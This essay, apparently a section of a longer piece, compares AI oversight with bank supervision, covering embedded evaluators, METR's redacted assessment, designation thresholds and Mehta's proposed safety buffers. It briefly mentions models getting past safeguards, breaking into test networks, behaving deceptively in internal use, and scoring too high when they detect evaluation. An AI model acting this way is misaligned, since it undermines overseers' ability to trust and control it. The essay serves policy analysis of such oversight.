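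The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an analysis in the publication Transformer, reports that the draft would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. This is much closer to bank supervision, because the evaluators could stay even if the company disliked their findings, and their agency could act on what they found. But the draft has only one Republican backer, most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and it would not solve the problems of pay and capture.

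### Evaluators inside the company

AI companies have started to let outside evaluators in without waiting for a law. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside the company with access close to an employee's. He cited bank supervision as a precedent. In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun work. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do.

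Anthropic has likened the arrangement to that of resident bank examiners. The physical access is similar, but the powers are very different:

| | US bank examiners | METR staff at Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who publishes? | The agency publishes stress test results and keeps examination reports confidential | METR, and Anthropic has no veto |
| Who can withhold details? | The agency | Anthropic, within set categories that it interprets |
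| Who can end the access? | Not the bank, because the law requires it | Anthropic, because no law requires it |
| Who can compel a change? | The agency | Not METR |

The right to publish is a real improvement. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed to their review under earlier terms that let Anthropic veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but readers had to rely on the company's restraint.

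Shortly before the October terms came out, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not fill the role of a bank regulator. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. It takes no cash from AI developers but accepts free access to their models for research, and that access is worth a lot of money. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding through a RAND Corporation programme to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

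The ties are a fair reason for doubt, but they do not show that METR has softened a finding. Gyges admits having no proof that anyone meant the RAND money for METR, and METR's later statement that Anthropic may have crossed a warning threshold is some evidence of independence. Gyges's points about size and authority are harder to answer. METR has about 35 employees to Anthropic's thousands, and METR's staff know that Anthropic can send them away. The October terms did not change either fact.

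Gyges also argues that societies mostly allow self-regulation in entertainment industries, such as film and video games, where government rules would raise free speech questions. FINRA is a counterexample, but brokerage firms cannot opt out of it and a government agency backs it, neither of which is true of METR.

Anthropic argues that embedded evaluators are useful because it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious people or reveal commercial secrets. Outsiders with deep access can examine that material and report their reasoning. When Anthropic announced its work with the consulting firm Accenture in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), it acknowledged that there were no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report. Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work, but Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic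 is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company has said pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic has set a target date of December 15, 2026 for a proposal on how governments could support embedded evaluators.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the technical argument. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. By then the company may have used the model internally for months, and it could already have caused harm there. Much of the risk also depends on the company, including whether its monitoring covers every use of the model and how staff respond to a warning. An outsider who can only send questions to the finished model learns none of this. Bank examiners read loan files because they face much the same problem. As an evaluator that wants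 this kind of work, Apollo has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument holds up whether or not the reader trusts Apollo.

OpenAI made similar agreements in November with the research organisations Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI (2026) explains in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. The company can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

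### When publishing a bank's result does harm

An honest result can set off a run on a weak bank, so *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure* (Goldstein and Leitner, 2018) analyses when a regulator should reveal what it knows. The invented example below simplifies the paper's argument.

Ten banks each lose their funding if investors value them below 1. Five are worth 1.4 and five are worth 0.8, but investors cannot tell which are which, so they value every bank at the average of 1.1 and all ten survive. If the regulator publishes each bank's value, the five weaker banks fail.

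Now suppose that times are worse, and the banks are worth 1.2 and 0.6. The average is 0.9, so all ten fail if the regulator keeps quiet. Publishing the values saves the five stronger banks. The regulator can do better still by giving a single passing grade to the five strong banks and two of the weak ones:

*average value of the group = (5 × 1.2 + 2 × 0.6) / 7 ≈ 1.03*

Investors know that the group includes two weak banks, but they fund all seven because the average is high enough. A third weak bank would lower the average to 0.975, and the whole group would fail.

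So the best amount of disclosure depends on how bad things are, and can lie between silence and full publication. The example treats the banks' values as fixed, but with a backstop like the one in 2009, publication can also push a bank worth 0.8 to raise enough capital to be worth 1.

### When publishing an AI result does harm

A developer with a bad evaluation might lose customers or investors, but it has no depositors who can all demand their money back on the same day. The greater danger is that an attacker could copy a published method for getting past a model's safeguards, or a rival could copy a published training technique. Grouping developers under one grade, as in the bank example, would not prevent this, so evaluators have to decide which details to withhold.

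Evaluators can sometimes publish a result easily without revealing sensitive details. They can report that a model broke into a test network in eight of ten attempts and leave out the software flaw it exploited. This is much harder when the secret is itself the evidence for the conclusion, as it was in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic gave METR data on training methods, computing power and unreleased models, along with interviews with staff.

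*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also reports METR's conclusion that AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

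METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it said it aimed to keep confidential details from helping competitors move faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

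Anthropic's stated reason is serious, since helping rivals to speed up could itself increase the danger. It also suits Anthropic commercially, and outsiders cannot tell how much each consideration influenced the decision. Nor can they check METR's judgment, which matters because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

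In September, Cotra (2026) of METR had explained in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* why this kind of secrecy is harmful. Cotra argues that the science of AI risk is too young for evaluators to issue verdicts that others must take on trust. If evaluators publish their evidence, outside scientists can reach their own conclusions and spot an evaluator who is careless or too friendly to the company. Developers can also learn safety methods from one another, but a detailed account of how a company trains and monitors its models may also help competitors in areas other than safety.

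Bank supervision can ease this conflict by letting examiners see a bank's secrets and act on them without publishing them, while the stress test results give the public something to judge. In AI, METR can see the secrets but cannot act on them, and no official has a standing right to see what Anthropic removed. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the assessment at all, but wants Congress to subpoena the company for the full version. A subpoena would produce the evidence as it stood in the autumn of 2026, and Congress would need another for the next model. A supervisor with continuing access could keep checking, and judge whether Anthropic had removed more than it needed to.

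## Which firms to cover and what to do after a bad result

Supervision is expensive, so officials have to choose which firms to cover. They also have to decide what a firm must do when they find a problem. Bank regulators concentrate on banks whose failure could bring down others, and they usually respond to a problem by requiring more capital. Trouble at one AI developer can also spread, though mostly in different ways, and no single remedy would suit all developers as well as capital suits banks.

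### How trouble spreads

Banks lend to one another and own many of the same assets. Suppose Bank B has $3 billion of equity and has lent $5 billion to Bank A. Bank A fails and repays only 60%, so Bank B loses $2 billion. The officials winding up Bank A then sell its bonds quickly, and the price of those bonds falls 5%. Bank B owns $30 billion of the same bonds and loses another $1.5 billion. It could have survived either loss alone, but together they exceed its equity, so it fails too. Systemic risk is the danger that a failure or shock will spread this way until much of the system stops working.

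*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), which proposes AI rules modelled on bank regulation, lists links between AI developers that could play a similar role. They include shared base models, training data, cloud providers and software tools, and staff who move between companies. The closest match for a shared asset is a shared weakness, such as a method of getting past safeguards that works on several developers' models. A cloud provider is a bit like a common lender, because its failure could interrupt all its customers at once.

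Banks' debts to one another have no good counterpart among AI developers. If one developer has to withdraw its model, its rivals will probably gain customers. Its users are in more danger than its rivals. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, imagine a system on which hundreds of millions of people, businesses and government agencies rely. A single successful attack on it could make software malfunction across the economy, even if the model had no catastrophic abilities.

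Mehta wants a government coordinator to watch for these patterns, for example when the same attack works at two developers within a set period. No single developer could see that. But Mehta concedes that bank regulators needed decades of reporting before they could measure the links between banks, and nobody has comparable data on AI.

### Testing banks against AI

The Bank of England will include a frontier AI scenario in its 2027 test of how financial firms cope with cyberattacks and breakdowns, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The test will examine how financial firms, not AI developers, respond to AI-related disruption and restore services such as payments. A bank with good backups could do well even if the AI model behind the imagined attack remains just as dangerous.

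Officials are also considering an AI scenario for the Bank of England's next system-wide exercise, which would study banks and other investors together. They had made no decision by October, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). One worry is that AI trading agents would all react to a shock by selling. In *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, Meng and Chen (2026) model investors whose AI systems share an error, so the investors make the same mistake even if they start with different investments. Using the holdings of 10,957 institutional investors, Meng and Chen estimate that this effect could make extreme losses 18 to 54% larger. The estimate depends heavily on their model, and quarterly holdings data cover few crises.

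These exercises could still help with AI oversight by showing which AI suppliers many banks depend on, though someone else would have to examine the suppliers' models. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns that AI is deepening the links between financial firms through common technologies and providers.

### Designation and its limits

Designation is an official finding that a firm matters so much to the whole system that stricter rules apply to it. Regulators score the largest international banks on size, links with other firms, complexity, cross-border business and how hard their services would be to replace. A higher score means a larger capital surcharge.

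Other financial firms have been harder to designate. After the 2008 crisis, Congress allowed a council of US regulators, the Financial Stability Oversight Council, to designate them one at a time. It chose four, including the insurer MetLife. MetLife persuaded a court to overturn its designation in 2016, and by the end of 2018 none of the four was still designated. The council strengthened its approach in 2023, then proposed in 2026 to reverse part of that change. Mehta takes this as evidence that designation depends on politics. A large AI developer could afford a similar legal fight.

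A fixed size threshold avoids these fights but can leave out a firm that matters, as it did with Silicon Valley Bank (SVB). In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold for automatically applying the stricter rules to a bank from $50 billion to $250 billion. The Federal Reserve (the Fed) could still apply them to banks above $100 billion, but in 2019 it gave many of those banks lighter requirements. According to the Fed's *Key Takeaways* from its 2023 review of SVB's failure, the bank grew from $71 billion of assets to over $211 billion between 2019 and 2021. It then had a long transition before the rules for larger banks fully applied. Its first Fed stress test was due in 2024, but the Fed calculates that the earlier rules would have required one in 2020.

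On March 9, 2023, depositors withdrew more than $40 billion from SVB, and managers expected another $100 billion to leave the next day. California's bank regulator closed the bank on March 10. Two days later, US authorities guaranteed all its deposits to prevent a wider panic, although the rules had not treated it as a bank whose failure would threaten the financial system.

An earlier stress test might not have saved SVB. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174*, the 2022 scenario assumed falling interest rates, the opposite of what hurt the bank. The scenarios had almost always combined a recession with falling rates, except in 2013 and 2015, according to CU Times' *Fed's Bank Tests Overlooked Risk of Rapid Rise in Interest Rates* (2023). Even a rising-rate scenario might not have raised SVB's capital requirement. Feldberg's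 testimony to Congress, *Stress Testing* (2024), cites a bank lobby group's analysis, which found that higher rates would also have increased SVB's interest income, offsetting some of its losses. Feldberg wants more varied scenarios but accepts that the group has a point.

A rule requiring banks to hold enough liquid assets, which they can quickly turn into cash to repay depositors, looks more promising. The Federal Reserve estimates that under the earlier rules SVB would have been about $14 billion short of such assets in February 2023, though it might have managed its business differently under those rules. SVB had also failed its own tests of whether it could meet withdrawals. It changed the assumptions so that the measured risk fell, without fully fixing the problem. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) cautions that staff wrote the review of SVB with hindsight and in under seven weeks.

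Long transition periods would be worse for AI. SVB's first stress test was scheduled for three years after it grew past the threshold, and an AI developer could release several generations of models in that time.

### Compute, revenue or research spending

AI laws already use thresholds, often based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and officials can also designate models below that threshold. California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and puts the heaviest duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also has a $500 million revenue threshold.

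A developer can build a highly capable model without crossing a compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of o1-mini, a small OpenAI model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding because it used more computing power to work through each question. A rule that applied California's compute threshold to each model separately would probably miss such a model. SB 53 does better because its general duties apply to any developer with at least one model over the threshold, but the reports it requires for each new frontier model don't cover models below it.

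Ball and Ramakrishnan add that training compute is hard to define. Regulators would have to decide whether to count failed training runs or the compute used to generate artificial training data, and a developer could exploit whatever they decided. Dangerous behaviour would be a worse trigger for regulation, because developers could stay unregulated by not looking for it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead, an approach they call entity-based regulation. As an illustration, they suggest covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research last year or plans to this year. Regulators could then deal with risks that no single model creates, such as the theft of a secret training method, sabotage by an employee, or two models that are dangerous only in combination. They compare AI to finance, where a breakdown in a bank's procedures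 can make a safe product risky overnight. A medicine, by contrast, rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory.

A spending trigger would also cover a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing, which a revenue trigger would miss. Counting planned spending would bring in a fast-growing laboratory before the year was over. A developer might split its spending among several companies to avoid the trigger, but banking law already has tests for common control, and there are few enough frontier developers that such a split would be easy to spot.

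The more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to cheap models from companies well below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this, but argue that the most advanced developers would still need their own rules because the newest risks are likely to appear there first. That is a sound reason for covering the largest developers, but it doesn't solve the problem of dangerous models from companies below the threshold.

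### Mehta's safety buffers

Mehta proposes a system for models that developers use internally, which are often more capable than released models and mostly fall outside existing law. Developers and outside researchers would report dangers to a government clearinghouse, which would pass these reports to expert groups with responses prepared in advance. Three measures would determine how tightly a developer had to restrict each model.

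Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

*ECAR = C × A × R*

C is the model's effective training compute. A is its autonomy, and R is its reach, meaning the share of other systems and users it could affect. A and R run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the industry.

Mehta gives the example of an internal research agent with C = 3 × 10^26, autonomy A = 0.70 and reach R = 0.15, which makes its ECAR 3.15 × 10^25. Because the developer has disclosed only some of the agent's capabilities, officials use the top of the plausible range for autonomy (0.85) and reach (0.25). This raises the score to about 6.4 × 10^25, so the incomplete disclosure moves the agent into the strictest tier, which starts at 5 × 10^25.

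Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH) measures how much time experts have spent attacking the model to find its weaknesses:

*CRTH = the sum, over all testers, of hours × independence weight × access weight*

The access weight is 1.0 for full access to the model's internals, 0.7 for permission to retrain it, 0.4 for enhanced use through a programming interface and 0.2 for ordinary use, known as black-box access. Suppose an in-house team with an independence weight of 0.5 spends 400 hours with full access, while fully independent testers spend 1,000 hours with black-box access. With these invented independence weights, each group adds the same amount:

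*400 × 0.5 × 1.0 = 200 and 1,000 × 1.0 × 0.2 = 200*

Mehta says the access weights are also only illustrative. A bigger weakness is that the measure counts effort but not findings, so testers who broke the safeguards every day would add as many hours as testers who never broke them.

The Alignment Robustness Score (ARS) runs from 0 to 1 and has no formula yet. It would combine results on how consistently a model refuses harmful requests, follows its rules and limits its use of tools under pressure. The score could be too high if the model can tell it is being evaluated.

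These measures would set the AI equivalent of a capital buffer, which would consist of restrictions and extra testing. The research agent has 588 weighted hours of testing, below the minimum of 1,000, and a robustness score of 0.62, below the minimum of 0.75. Its developer would therefore have to cut the agent off from the software pipeline until an independent audit, stop giving it new users or tools, and pay for more outside evaluation.

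The restrictions would also tighten across the industry when capabilities surged. Bank regulators similarly build up a countercyclical capital buffer in good times and release it in a downturn so that banks can keep lending. The UK buffer stood at 2% in July 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publishes latest Financial Stability Report* (2026). Mehta's trigger would be a Capability Surge Index based on the recent growth of ECAR at the leading developers, along with benchmark trends and the results of dangerous-capability tests. Officials could depart from the index, but they would have to explain their decisions publicly with reference to it. An alarming enough test result could tighten the restrictions at once.

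ECAR measures autonomy and reach relative to the industry's leaders, so a general increase in either may not show up in the score. If every developer's systems became twice as autonomous, A, the autonomy input, would stay the same for all of them. The other inputs might pick up the change, but ECAR would miss part of the industry-wide build-up that macroprudential supervision is meant to catch.

Mehta would also designate some laboratories as Systemically Important AI Institutions. These laboratories would face larger buffers because of their overall capabilities, concentration of computing power or importance to other systems, regardless of how any one model scores. The paper gives no numerical cut-off for designation, and nobody has tested the scheme.

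### Where the comparison with capital breaks down

Mehta concedes four limits to the comparison. An examiner can check a bank's capital against its accounts, but AI capability has no equivalent accounts. Markets constantly reprice a bank's risk, but nothing similar happens to the risk an AI developer creates. AI capabilities change within weeks or quarters, while credit cycles last years. Finally, AI has no equivalent to a lender of last resort, the central bank that provides emergency money in a panic.

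One objection is that the scheme would make guesses look rigorous and give false reassurance. Mehta replies that the function of each banking tool matters, not its exact form, and that pilot exercises could test and correct the measures. This reply is reasonable on speed, since officials could update AI restrictions far more often than bank capital rules, but it is weaker on measurement. The proposed exercises would simulate events such as the theft of a model and record how quickly people responded. They could show that the reporting system worked without showing that a model with a higher ECAR was more dangerous.

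The lack of market pricing could be partly fixable. Investors in an AI developer care about its profits, but much of the harm from an accident might fall on other people. Strict liability or compulsory insurance would make the developer pay for more of that harm, although insurers would struggle to price a catastrophe with no precedent. The lack of a lender of last resort is the hardest gap to fill. In 2009 the Treasury could put money into a weak bank within months, but no government could buy back a dangerous model that had already spread.

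### What could take the place of capital

Capital is such a useful remedy because it absorbs losses of any kind. A bank with another $1 billion of equity is safer whether its next problem is bad mortgages or fraud. AI developers have no all-purpose cushion, so the remedy has to match the weakness:

- *Users can get past the safeguards.* The developer could delay the release or limit it to vetted customers until the safeguards improve.
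- *Security is weak.* Delay does little here, since thieves can steal an unreleased model. The developer needs better protection and might have to stop training a more capable model until it has it.
- *The model behaves deceptively in internal use.* The developer could take away its tools or go back to an older model.
- *The developer plans to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it work.* Any remedy has to come first, because nobody can recall the copies.

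An AI regulator could tighten restrictions in steps, as bank regulators do with dividends. It could begin by stopping a developer from adding users or tools, then restrict internal use, and halt training only in the worst cases. Officials would probably be more willing to take a small step early than to shut down a company's main product. But limits on bank dividends apply automatically because regulators broadly trust the capital ratio. Until AI has a measure as trustworthy, an official will have to decide when to take each step.

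Large banks also write "living wills", plans for their own orderly failure, and Mehta suggests similar shutdown plans for AI models. A developer would work out in advance which customers and internal systems depend on a model and how they could switch to another. These plans could partly serve as a backstop. Officials may avoid finding a widely used model unsafe if they cannot replace it, much as they may avoid a tough bank test if they have no rescue money. Voluntary promises are a poor substitute. According to Mehta, Anthropic's earlier safety policies included commitments to pause, but its 2026 rewrite replaced them with safety roadmaps and risk reports.

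### Common standards without a global regulator

A developer that faces strict rules in one country might move its work to another. Banks can do the same, yet there is no global bank regulator. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors, agrees on minimum standards, which have legal force in a country only once that country adopts them. The Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up in 2009, coordinates policy for the wider financial system and publishes the annual list of systemically important banks. Its policies also have no legal force until countries adopt them.

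Both bodies use peer review to put pressure on their members. The Basel Committee sends reviewers from other countries to compare a member's rules with the standards, and publishes a grade. In 2014 it graded the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades, but the EU kept some of the exceptions the reviewers had criticised.

The United States never adopted the committee's standard on interest-rate risk, although Canada, the UK and the EU did. As Feldberg explains, the 2016 version flags a bank if a specified change in rates would reduce the economic value of its equity by more than 15% of its Tier 1 capital. SVB's filings showed that a two-point rise would have reduced that value by 22% in 2020 and 35% in 2021. These figures are only roughly comparable with the 15% threshold because SVB measured the fall as a share of economic value, not Tier 1 capital,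 but they were high enough to justify a closer look. Under the standard, supervisors are expected to make a flagged bank raise capital or reduce the risk.

The nearest AI counterpart is the international network of government AI institutes, which ten members launched in November 2024 to share research and run joint tests. The members did not commit to common minimum rules or graded reviews of one another. China was not a founding member, although it has belonged to the Basel Committee since 2009.

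Mehta thinks an agreement among the United States, the EU and one other major jurisdiction would do much to stop developers from seeking out jurisdictions with weak rules. But the Basel Committee's members already had legal power over their banks when they agreed on its standards. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation cannot even require a developer to report an incident.
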